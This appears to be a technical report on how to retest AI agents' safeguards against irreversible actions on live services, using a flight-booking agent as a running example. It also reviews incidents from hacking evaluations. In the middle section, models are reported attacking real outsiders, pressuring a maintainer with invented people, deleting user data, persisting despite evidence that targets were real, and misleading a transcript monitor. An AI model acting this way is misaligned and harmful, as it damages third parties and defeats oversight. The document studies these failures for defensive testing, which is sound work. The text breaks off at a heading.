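# Retesting safeguards against irreversible AI agent actions on live services without causing harm

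## Why a safeguard against irreversible actions is hard to retest

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts on a user's behalf. It clicks through websites, calls APIs and runs commands until it reaches a goal the user described in ordinary words. Much of this happens on live services, the websites and APIs that real customers use, rather than on test copies. Booking.com's agent Lola, new in September 2026, can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*, 2026). In November, the travel technology company Travelport, Mastercard and two partners demonstrated a live purchase in which an agent searched for a flight, booked it, paid and obtained the ticket, but this was not yet a product (FinWave Japan, *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了*, 2026).

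An AI agent that can make payments may pay for the wrong thing. An irreversible action is one that can't be undone, or can be undone only at a loss to someone, such as a non-refundable payment, a sent message or a deletion without backup. A safeguard is anything meant to stop an agent's wrong action before it takes effect. Developers test their safeguards, but services, agents and safeguards keep changing afterwards, so the safeguards need retesting. If a safeguard fails during a retest on the live service, the test could carry out the action the safeguard is meant to prevent.

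### A booking agent and its safeguards

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a flight from Boston to Denver on 14 March, for less than $400. The agent can use an online travel agency account and a saved card, and it may buy non-refundable fares, since those are usually cheaper. It can search, compare and fill in names as often as it likes with little consequence. Clicking "Pay" is the commit step, the single request or click that makes the action take effect. Two safeguards come before this step. First, an automated reviewer, a second model, compares the proposed click with the traveller's instructions and approves or blocks it. If it approves, a confirmation prompt shows the flight and the price, and the traveller has to accept.

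Google's browser agent has nearly this arrangement. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that sees only metadata about each proposed action and vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. The agent also tries to pause for permission before a purchase, a payment or a message. Fixed rules and permission limits supplement these two checks. Sites on a sensitive list, such as banks, trigger a prompt regardless of any model's judgment, and the agent may click and type only on sites relevant to the task. In the Travelport demonstration, the fixed rule was in the payment system, which stops any payment that does not match the itinerary and amount the user approved.

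A confirmation prompt can get weaker while its code stays the same, because people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic reports this in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the automated reviewer in its coding agent, where it also says that users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show that prompts fail, since most of those actions may well have deserved approval.

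### Degrees of irreversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. The last column applies them to the booking agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Searching for fares |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Changing a saved seat preference |
| R2, compensable | A known further step at a bounded cost | Cancelling for a fixed fee |
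| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Pleading with customer service for a refund |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists | Buying a fare with no right to a refund; messaging a hotel |

Exact restoration has three conditions in their scheme: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever acted can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A ticket purchase fails the last two, because only the seller can return the money and the seller has already received the order. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, counts an action as irreversible only if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. The definition above is wider because it also includes a purchase that can be cancelled for a $150 fee, which is not prohibitive but still leaves somebody $150 poorer.

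An undo command does not guarantee that a tester can clean up safely after a failed test. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database experiments, another writer added a row to a table that the agent had created. Dropping the table then returned the database to its original state but erased the other writer's row. Reviewers can also disagree about the labels. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the project's draft labels with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

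Whether an action can be undone often depends on how much time has passed. Gmail users can retract a message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on their settings, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. A deleted code repository stays recoverable for 90 days unless it belongs to a network of copies still in use, according to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*. For flights, the US Department of Transportation's *Refunds* describes a rule for tickets bought at least seven days before departure, under which the airline must offer either a full refund within 24 hours or a free 24-hour hold on the price, and can choose which. The rule does not cover online travel agencies, so our booking agent could buy the same seat at the same price from an airline and an agency, and have a 24-hour refund right only on the airline's ticket.

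Providers, the organisations that run live services, also change their terms. Airbnb's *Cancellation policies for your home* lists the rules for short stays before and after 1 October 2025. Under the old "Firm" policy, a guest who booked 20 days ahead and cancelled 36 hours later got a full refund; under the new one, the guest gets half. A guest who books ten days ahead and cancels within an hour used to get half and now gets a full refund. A safeguard with the old cancellation windows written into it would now overstate the first guest's refund and understate the second's. Airbnb also lets hosts offer a cheaper non-refundable rate, which an agent told to save money will tend to pick. It sometimes tests cancellation policies that its help page does not list.

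### What a test has to find out

Three questions are easy to confuse: what the agent proposes, what the safeguard does with the proposal, and what the service does if the action goes through. In the example, the agent might propose a flight on 14 April instead of 14 March. The reviewer might catch the wrong month or miss it, and the travel agency might charge the card at once, hold the seat for a day, or reject the card. A method can answer one of these questions without answering the others. If a reviewer blocks every wrong date in a test set, the result shows how the safeguard behaved on those cases, but not how often the agent picks wrong dates or whether the agency would have refunded the bookings.

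For the safeguard's part, two rates summarise the result. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard lets through (also called the false-negative rate). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks (the false-positive rate). Imagine 1,000 proposed payments, 20 of them dangerous:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 17 | 49 |
| Let through | 3 | 931 |
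| Total | 20 | 980 |
| Rate | Miss rate: 3/20 = 15% | False alarm rate: 49/980 = 5% |

A single accuracy figure would be misleading. This safeguard is right 948 times in 1,000, but one that let everything through would be right 980 times and stop nothing. There is also a tradeoff between missing dangerous actions and raising false alarms. Anthropic's reviewer starts with a fast filter tuned to miss little, which produces many false alarms. A slower second check removes most of those alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through. The miss rate after both checks was 17% on a small set of real cases.

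The miss rate can only be measured on dangerous proposals, which are scarce. Even if the safeguard had caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, so a tester needs many dangerous proposals. On the live service with a working card, each miss results in a real ticket purchase.

### The difficulty, premise by premise

The trouble with retesting can be written as an argument:

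1. A test result holds for the versions of the agent, the safeguard and the service that took part in the test.
2. Those versions change.
3. Only the live service can show whether the result still holds.
4. On the live service, a test that the safeguard fails carries out the action.
5. Nobody can undo the action.

If all five are true, nobody can check whether the safeguard still works without risking the harm it should prevent.

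There is good evidence that test results depend on the version tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a new model, built to work alone for long periods, failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. The company believes that test conditions never perfectly match real use and that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

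After a test, the agent, its users and the service can all change, which is called drift. The agent's developer may switch to a new model. The rates measured for Anthropic's reviewer apply to the model it ran on, Sonnet 4.6, and the instructions it was given. Users may grow careless. The service may change its rules, as United Airlines did when it banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, which Stoltz noted in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (2026). Smaller changes can do more damage because nobody announces them. If the travel agency replaces its checkout page with a "Book now" button that charges the saved card, a prompt triggered by the word "Pay" will never appear. An operator can keep an old agent and an old reviewer running for a while, but customers can't stop the travel agency from changing its service.

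It is less clear that retesting requires the live service. Parker describes automated attacks on sandboxed websites, which Google reruns to catch regressions when its engineers change the browser agent. These tests cover Google's own changes but cannot detect changes to live websites, such as a travel agency moving a button.

A tester could build a copy of the travel agency's site and test there. *WebHarbor* (2026) provides 153 replica websites and 3,518 tasks, including bookings and purchases. Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 percentage points higher on the replicas than on the live sites, though their ranking stayed the same. *WebHarbor* attributes the gap to reduced interference from changing content and access restrictions. Removing that interference helps when comparing agents, but it makes the replicas unsuitable for retesting a safeguard, because the tester wants to know about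 the changes on the live site. *WebHarbor* also warns that strong performance on the replicas does not guarantee safe behaviour on live websites. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025), an older set of replicas, includes an airline site modelled on United's, with fixed prices, availability and dates and no bot detection. An agent could keep booking flights there even if United had banned it from the live site.

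Recopying sites frequently would help somewhat, and it has become cheap. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, cloned 149 sites automatically at an average cost of $3.60 and under an hour and a half each. But their coding agent works from screenshots, which do not show what happens to the money after the click. *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark that sets agents state-changing tasks on live sites, describes the choice between live sites and copies as a trade-off between realism and reproducibility.

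Testing the reviewer on a live service does harm only when the test finds a flaw. A working reviewer blocks the click, but if the reviewer fails, the action goes through unless something else stands between the click and the service. A tester could limit the harm by picking a fare with a refund window. However, this changes the test, since a reviewer might properly allow a refundable purchase and block a non-refundable one.

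Each method for retesting denies one or another of these premises.

| Method | What the tester does | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Test account | Lets the action happen on an account that the tester owns and uses only for tests | That nobody can undo the action; where that remains true, the tester aims to bear the loss |
| Read-only probe or dry run | Reads the service's state, or asks the service to check an action without performing it | That a failed test carries out the action |
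| Canary task with interception | Plants a task with a known right answer and blocks the commit step before it reaches the service | That a failed test carries out the action |
| Shadow mode | Runs the agent or safeguard on real work and records its decisions without letting them take effect | That a failed test carries out the action |
| Replay | Gives recorded sessions to a new agent or safeguard, often with a tool simulator, a model that invents the replies of outside tools | That only the live service will do |
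| Provider cooperation | Uses a test version of the service, or has the provider reverse test transactions | That only the live service will do, or that nobody can undo the action |

Results from these methods apply only to the versions tested, and versions change, so each test needs repeating. The methods also differ in how much of the action they carry out. Interception, shadow mode and replay all stop before the service receives the commit step, so they don't show how the service would respond to it. A dry run gives a better indication, provided that the service's check matches its real processing. A test account can show the service's actual response, because the purchase really goes through.

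## How tests on live systems have harmed outsiders

A failed test that ends in a real purchase may harm other people as well as the tester. If the booking agent buys a seat for the wrong day, the airline holds that seat for a passenger who will never turn up, and a real traveller may find the flight full. The false booking stays in the airline's records until someone cancels it.

A test can harm third parties, meaning people and organisations with no part in it, who may lose money, data or time. It can also harm the provider, whose staff have to sort out false orders and whose terms the test may breach. Testers may lose money or an account, or face a legal claim, but they can accept such losses only for themselves. A test can also leave accounts, messages or files on the live service, which may do no harm until a person or another agent comes across them.

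The most serious recent cases come from tests of how well AI agents can hack. Some of the testers believed their agents could not reach anything outside the test.

### The UK AI Security Institute, July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. Each run put an agent in a simulated network and gave it a challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI deliberately gave the agent internet access so it could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

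In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

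AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms. It helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. During the exercise, one agent had posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, which made the measurements less reliable because AISI had designed the runs to be independent of each other.

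AISI names several causes. The agents were persistent, and the task was hard. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The runs had no real-time monitor. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI then stopped every run within about an hour.

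Another cause was that AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Drift can therefore make a test dangerous as well as inaccurate. A tester who reruns last year's procedure with this year's agent takes a different risk, even if every setting is unchanged.

AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by then the organisation had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. Staff now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

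### Anthropic's four incidents

AISI had chosen to leave the internet open, but Anthropic thought its tests were offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The company began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. In all four, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment left it online.

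| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Effect on outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The exercise pointed towards a public software repository, which turned out to be the real one | 15 outside systems ran a malicious package; the model entered one company's database | The session timed out while the model prepared another package |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | The model downloaded the company's user data and deleted a user account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model lost access |
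| Internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | The model broke into unrelated companies' systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The model disabled its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | The model changed settings on a stranger's machine and read one person's details | The model used up its budget |

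When Anthropic contacted the first three organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. A tester who waits for complaints may therefore never learn that a test did damage. Looking for the damage afterwards is laborious. Anthropic eventually scanned some 481 million transcripts for further cases and found none as severe.

In its July report, Anthropic blamed operations more than the models. The prompts had said there was no internet, so it was arguably reasonable for the models to mistake real systems for simulated ones. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and that it should not have inferred what they believed from what they wrote. The July explanation had never fit Opus 4.7 well, because that model described the company as real in its reasoning and assumed that attacking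 it was allowed.

For Mythos 5, the company first checked whether the model could recognise evidence that a system was real. It showed separate copies of the model each reply the systems had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding history. These copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly contained that judgement for about 1% of the replies.

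Anthropic then used resampling, restarting the model from a chosen point in the recorded run with the evidence edited, to see whether it would act differently. One restart point came just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. When Anthropic added signs of a real network, the share of restarts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of restarts, about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative 22% of the time.

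Explicit limits worked better than hints, but were less effective when they appeared further back in the conversation. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of restarts when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last message before its next move, but in 40% when the reminder was three turns further back. Added evidence that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behavior. A notice on the company's system denying permission cut its rate of action from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was just reading. A firm note from the operator brought the rate to zero.

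The research model was the only one to stop on its own, but this was luck. When it was restarted from the point where it had backed off, it backed off again within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It gave up far more readily when the instructions offered a way to end a broken task without penalty. With those instructions, it quit within four turns every time when restarted from the moment it found its target gone.

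AISI ran similar experiments on its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the running summary the agent used to track its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually answered that doing so would harm a real person. Adding a section that instructed it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that real people would come to harm.

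A plain statement of the facts stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test but not in AISI's. The difference may be due to placement, since Anthropic put its statement in the latest output and AISI put its information in a summary of earlier work. Both teams used simulated replies so that nothing could reach the internet. Both also restarted the model partway through a run that had already gone wrong, which may have made it more likely to continue, so the percentages are rough. Still, in both sets of experiments, the model's account of its situation did not reliably predict what it did next.

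A test's harmlessness must not depend on what the prompt tells the agent or on what the agent concludes. Someone testing the booking agent might add to the prompt, as a precaution, that the card is a dummy and no real purchase can occur. If the tester is wrong and the card works, the agent has less reason to hesitate. The added sentence also makes the test less informative, because an agent may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested.

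False reassurance can also mislead a safeguard. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

### Hacking evaluations and ordinary tests

These incidents show how a test can escape, but they give little evidence of how often an ordinary test of a safeguard would do so. The testers had asked the agents to break into computers, removed the filters in the public versions, and in several runs given them tasks they could not complete as intended. The rate of 10 runs in 122 is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a test of a flight booking goes wrong. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and its usual safeguards would have provided some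 protection. The automated reviewer in its coding agent would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the reviewer's instructions permit hacking exercises and the run looked like one.

Some models also push past limits in tasks that don't involve hacking. Anthropic gave its models simulated software and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. A safeguard test could create the same situation by accident. If the tester blocks the payment page and the agent has no way to report failure, the agent may look for another way to pay.

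Tests that involved no AI have also reached the public. On 3 July 2017, after US markets had closed early for a holiday, financial websites showed Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and other shares all at $123.47. Nasdaq had sent out test data as part of its normal evening procedure. This was harmless only if every recipient recognised it as test data, and outside data services had passed it on as real. Trading was unaffected, but anyone checking Amazon's price on those websites saw a fall of nearly 90%.

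The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 did more damage. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message that included both the word "exercise" and the words "this is not a drill". Investigators from the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, reported that one officer said he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt. People across the state received phone alerts telling them to seek shelter from an incoming missile, and did not receive a correction for 38 minutes.

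The agency required officers to confirm an alert before sending it, but the confirmation prompt used the same wording for tests and real alerts, and it could not stop an officer who meant to send the warning. Drills and live alerts ran through the same software, and one person could send an alert alone. The drill was safe only if everyone on duty understood that it was a drill, and a similar assumption failed in Anthropic's tests. Afterwards the agency required a second person to approve each alert.

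### Rules for containing a test

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), government guidance issued in November 2026 on testing AI agents safely, warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. AISI (2026) had drawn much the same conclusion in October, writing that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The Australian guidance concerns high-risk tests of hacking ability and does not cover the live environments in which agents work, so anyone testing ordinary safeguards has to adapt it.

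The first step is to work out how the agent could misuse each of its tools, permissions and connections, and then to remove any the test does not need. The Australian guidance recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that the tester can quickly revoke. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets out rules for the company's testing partners, bars internet access by default in hacking tests. A test on a live service can't follow that rule, but the tester can come close by letting the agent reach only the travel agency's site. A card with a low limit would cap the loss if the agent paid. These limits have to be enforced outside the agent, so that it can't change them whatever it concludes.

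Testers also need to check that the barrier is in place. Anthropic's environment had been open since at least January, and neither the company nor its partner knew until July. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model under test try to escape first, offline and under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. For the booking agent, testers could run a simpler check by sending a harmless request to a forbidden address and confirming that it fails. They also need to reassess what the agent may reach whenever a new model replaces the old one.

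The task should be possible, and the agent should have a working way to give up. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution, because agents that find a target offline tend to look elsewhere. It also wants every prompt to state the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, when the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false. Since reminders become less effective within a few turns, such wording can only supplement the barrier.

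A person or an automated monitor has to watch the test while it runs and be able to stop it. Anthropic wants the monitor to be given the scope of the exercise and to track the model's actions and network traffic as well as its reasoning. The Australian guidance adds that testers should rehearse the emergency shutdown and make sure operators can isolate systems. If the test involves a purchase, the monitor has to intervene before the step that commits it.

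Cleaning up is easier if the tester lists in advance everything the test may create and has a contact at the provider who can help remove it. After each run, the tester can check the live service against the list and find a stray booking before the airline does or the next agent uses it.

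## Dedicated test accounts

A dedicated test account is kept only for tests. The tester registers with the travel agency as a customer, saves a card and lets the booking agent book a ticket. If the reviewer misses a wrong date, the tester pays for the ticket.

A test account on the live service goes through the same checkout as any other customer's account. If the provider replaced its "Pay" button this morning, a test this afternoon will use the new button. The provider's sandbox, a separate version of the service with invented data and no real money, may lag behind the live version.

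### Owning both ends

Most online actions involve another party, such as the recipient of a message or the buyer in a sale. In a closed loop, the tester controls the accounts on both sides, so a completed action affects nobody else. Harshdeep Singh, an engineer at Facebook, described such a loop when the company introduced new test users for app developers. One test user sends a friend request and another accepts it, and neither can interact with real users. A tester needs two addresses on an email service, or a buyer account and a seller account on a marketplace.

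The agent's mistakes also have to stay inside the loop. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the reviewer catches a message to the wrong person. The tester tells the agent to write to Anna, and the address book lists an Anna and an Anne, both at the tester's own addresses. If the agent chooses Anne and the reviewer misses the error, the message arrives in the tester's other inbox. But the agent may make a mistake nobody planned for, such as copying an address from a web page, and then a stranger gets the message. An outgoing mail filter that rejects every address except the tester's own would prevent this, provided the agent can't change the filter.

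The tester also needs to see any messages the test account receives. Developers cannot read email sent to the test accounts that Meta provides for its headsets, so they could not check whether a receipt had arrived there.

For the booking agent the loop stays open at one end. The tester can be the customer but not the airline.

### Setting up an account and resetting it

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 127 tasks, some on Notion and GitHub through the services' official interfaces. Each run prepared a starting state, let the agent work, checked the result with a script, and restored the starting state. A safeguard test can use this cycle if the tester also limits what the agent can spend and whom it can reach, and records what it leaves behind.

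The tester first seeds the account, which means filling it with data that makes the dangerous action possible. For example, to test whether an agent cancels the wrong trip, the account needs at least two trips. This is skilled work. Even with AI help, an expert took three to five hours to create each *MCPMark* task, including the instruction and the checking script.

The card needs a spending cap high enough for a wrong purchase to succeed. Otherwise, the bank will decline the purchase and end the test before the agency has done anything. The expected loss is the number of dangerous proposals multiplied by the miss rate and the cost of each miss. With 20 dangerous proposals, a miss rate of 15% and $400 fares, that is $1,200. Using 200 proposals would give a much firmer estimate of the miss rate but raise the expected loss to $12,000. Switching to $20 coach tickets would cut the expected loss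 for 200 proposals to $600, but the reviewer may be more lenient about $20 than about $400.

After the run, the tester checks the account itself, because the agent's closing message may be wrong. For a booking, the tester checks the order history, the card statement and the inbox. The script that does this checking also needs testing. Wu and colleagues had their experts alter the final state to confirm that the script could recognise a failure as well as a success.

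Finally, the tester uses the record of the run to clean up and resets the account. Without a reset, an agent asked a second time to "cancel the Denver trip" would find no trip to cancel. Repeated attempts are necessary because agents are inconsistent. The best model in *MCPMark* solved 53% of the tasks on an average attempt, but only 34% on all four attempts.

### Two hundred tasks on live accounts

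*WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) needed test accounts on 28 live websites. It gave agents 138 security and privacy tasks, such as turning off marketing emails, making a code repository private or ending old login sessions. Agents attempted 62 of these tasks from two starting states, one with the relevant settings on and one with them off, for a total of 200 task instances.

The researchers considered using a fresh account for each run but rejected this because it would not scale. They do not report what a new account costs, but the number of accounts needed makes the decision easy to understand. Eight models attempted every instance twice, once with directions to the right settings page and once without, so a new account for each attempt could have required up to 3,200 registrations.

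The researchers created one Google account under an invented identity, used it to open accounts on the other sites, and reset those accounts between runs. A person clicked through the settings once while a browser extension recorded the clicks. Before each run, a script replayed them, changing only the switches in the wrong position, and then confirmed the result. Some tasks needed other preparation. For example, the researchers logged in five times for the task about old sessions.

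The reset mattered because the starting settings changed the results. Of the 62 paired tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 only when the settings began on and 8 only when they began off. It often flipped a switch that was already set correctly. A tester who always started from the same settings would have missed this.

Keeping the accounts usable took little time. During the experiments, Steam renamed a settings page from "Cookies and Browsing" to "Data and Browsing", the kind of change that can break a recording. Recording and testing a replacement took about two minutes on average, so replacing the recordings for all 138 tasks would take less than five hours. A failed recording is also an early sign that the page has changed and the safeguard needs another test. Running the agents took longer, at 15 to 18 hours for each full run. Anyone who repeats the study has to register new accounts and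 record new logins.

### Facebook's bots

The owner of a platform can build a much larger closed loop. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a simulation in which Facebook's bots befriended, messaged and tried to scam one another. The bots were test users on the company's real infrastructure, so their messages to one another passed through the same back-end code as messages between people.

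Facebook kept the bots apart from real users with the platform's own privacy rules and a software layer that restricted what each bot could do. It also separated the bots' activity from its production statistics and had to keep the bots from overloading or crashing the system. Read-only bots could use real data, but bots that wrote anything generally needed an invented social network to act on.

As a customer of the travel agency, the tester can't hide a booking from the airline's seat count, remove it from the agency's sales figures or fill the site with invented travellers. Facebook could also use its bots to look for drift. If a bot could read another bot's messages for the first time after a code change, the change had probably broken a privacy rule.

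An ordinary test account is more realistic than the WW bots in one respect, though. The bots called Facebook's internal software directly, without loading pages or pressing buttons, so a renamed button could disable a safeguard without affecting them. Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism (using the real system) from end-user realism (behaving like real people), and WW had more of the first than the second.

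Outside developers get a small part of what Facebook built for itself. Meta's *Test Users* describes simulated accounts that can't interact with real users and are exempt from the company's spam and fake-account detection. Meta has suspended the creation of new test accounts.

### What escapes the loop

An action in a closed loop of test accounts is harmless to others when the tester owns everything it affects, including any limited supply it draws on and any public number it changes.

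| Action that the safeguard misses | What escapes the loop | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging the tester's second address, changing a setting, deleting a seeded file | Nothing | Nobody |
| Paying the tester's own seller account | The fee | The tester |
| Deleting the test account | Nothing, but the account is gone | The tester |
| Posting a review of a real hotel | A changed public rating | The hotel and its future guests |
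| Booking the last seat | The seat | The traveller who wanted it |

Some actions in the first row are hard to test in other ways. *ClawBench*, which blocks the last request of each task, leaves out uncontrolled changes to account settings and chains of several irreversible steps. The agent can complete both on a test account.

Fees are tolerable for a few tests but add up over many. If a marketplace keeps 3%, each $400 payment between the tester's own accounts costs $12. Repeatedly moving money back and forth between two accounts with the same owner may also look like fraud, and the provider may freeze the accounts.

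Testing a safeguard against account deletion uses up one account each time the safeguard fails. At a miss rate of 15%, a hundred attempts would use up about 15 accounts, and the tester would have to replace and seed each one. An agent can also deactivate an account during a test of something else. Ramesh and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to sign out of Pinterest. It could not find the option, reasoned that deactivating the account would also sign it out, and deactivated it. Gemma 3 27B was supposed to restrict access to a dataset on Hugging Face but started signing up for a paid subscription. Its run ended before the payment page loaded. Either mistake could have harmed a customer if the agent had been using that customer's account.

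Reviews are harder to contain. If a hotel has four five-star reviews, a single one-star test review lowers its average to 4.2, and deleting the review later doesn't bring back guests who have already gone elsewhere. The tester could review a listing they created themselves, but strangers would see it and might try to book. Meta's *Test Pages* describes pages that avoid this problem because they can't interact with real Facebook users, but only a platform can offer them.

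Dedicated test accounts most clearly fail to prevent harm when a test books the last seat on a flight. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that help with everyday errands, forbids agents to help users reserve seats maliciously without paying. A tester pays and means no harm, but the traveller who wanted the seat still loses it. Testers can avoid most of the damage by choosing a half-empty flight and cancelling quickly, but then they can't find out whether a "last seat" warning hurries the agent or the reviewer into a mistake.

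### How test accounts differ from real ones

A new test account has no history, which can limit the faults that tests find. Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*, ran the same automated tests on Facebook, Messenger and Instagram with two sets of test users. One set was empty, as if the users had just joined, and the other had built up posts, messages and friendships by interacting in the WW simulation. Over ten versions of the apps, tests with the empty accounts found 260 distinct crashes, while tests with the other set found 560, including all 260 found with the empty accounts. Tests using accounts with a history also reached 61% more of the apps' entry points, which are typically screens.

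These were crashes in social apps, so the figures don't carry over to missed payments on a travel site, though the cause probably does. An empty travel account has no earlier trips to cancel by mistake, no loyalty points to waste and perhaps no one-click button for returning customers, so the agent has fewer ways to go wrong. A thorough tester still needs empty accounts as well as used ones, because some screens appear only to new users. The empty accounts reached 101 entry points that the others never did, partly because the apps guide new users through an introduction.

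Repeated testing also uses up an account's history. Eventually a test user has opened every message and has no notifications left to read, so Meta retires each automated test user after a set number of uses. A tester with three carefully aged travel accounts can't retire them often.

Fraud checks can make an agent's action look more or less harmful than it would be on a real customer's account. Meta's exemption lets its test users through more easily than real customers. An outsider's test account, which is new and run by software, may face more checks than a real customer's. If the agency declines the payment for that reason, a purchase that would have gone through on a customer's card looks harmless. Ramesh and colleagues used a browser designed to avoid bot detection and a program that solves captchas, but a provider's terms may forbid either. They also left out banks and sites that require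 a second login step or identity checks. Test accounts are therefore hardest to use on some of the services where a mistake would do the most harm.

What a site shows can depend on the user's location and account history. Cookie notices and privacy settings vary by country, and a travel agency may show a regular customer prices, defaults and saved cards that a new customer never sees. Results from a month-old test account in Boston therefore may not apply to older accounts or other countries.

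People using a test account also have little at stake. Someone who knows that the card belongs to the test budget may approve a prompt they would have read carefully at home, or may read every prompt carefully because they know someone is measuring them. The test data matters too. Engineers at Meta grew tired of working by hand with accounts full of random synthetic content, and the company let them choose subjects that interested them. A tester measuring how closely people read confirmation prompts would do well to use trips those people might really take.

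### What a completed purchase reveals

Testers need a test account to see what a completed action leads to. For example, a tester can buy a ticket described as refundable, cancel it an hour later and check the card statement to see whether the full fare comes back. If the agency keeps $50, a safeguard that treats the purchase as freely reversible is based on a false assumption, which testing the reviewer's judgement alone would not have revealed.

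This takes far fewer attempts than measuring a miss rate. A language model's decision may vary each time it is given the same proposal, while a refund rule usually produces the same result for the same fare and account. One purchase after each change of terms, and another every month or so to catch unannounced changes, would often be enough. These purchases would not cover every fare, or every customer if the provider is testing different rules on different people.

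The tester has to check whether the action took effect. In *WebSP-Eval*, Ramesh and colleagues used a panel of models to judge success from the agents' actions and screenshots. This was enough to catch Gemini 3 Pro when it switched off two kinds of email on Steam but never pressed "Save Changes". The study did not check whether the websites honoured the settings that agents saved. The owner of a test account can check this by waiting a few weeks to see whether the emails stop.

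## Read-only probing and dry runs

A purchase on a test account shows what the travel agency really does with the money, but it risks a fare and may take a seat from another traveller. A tester can check many of the facts a safeguard relies on without buying anything. A read-only probe can be as simple as loading a page and noting the wording of a button. A dry run sends the action to the service, which checks it but does not perform it.

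### Five assumptions about a booking site

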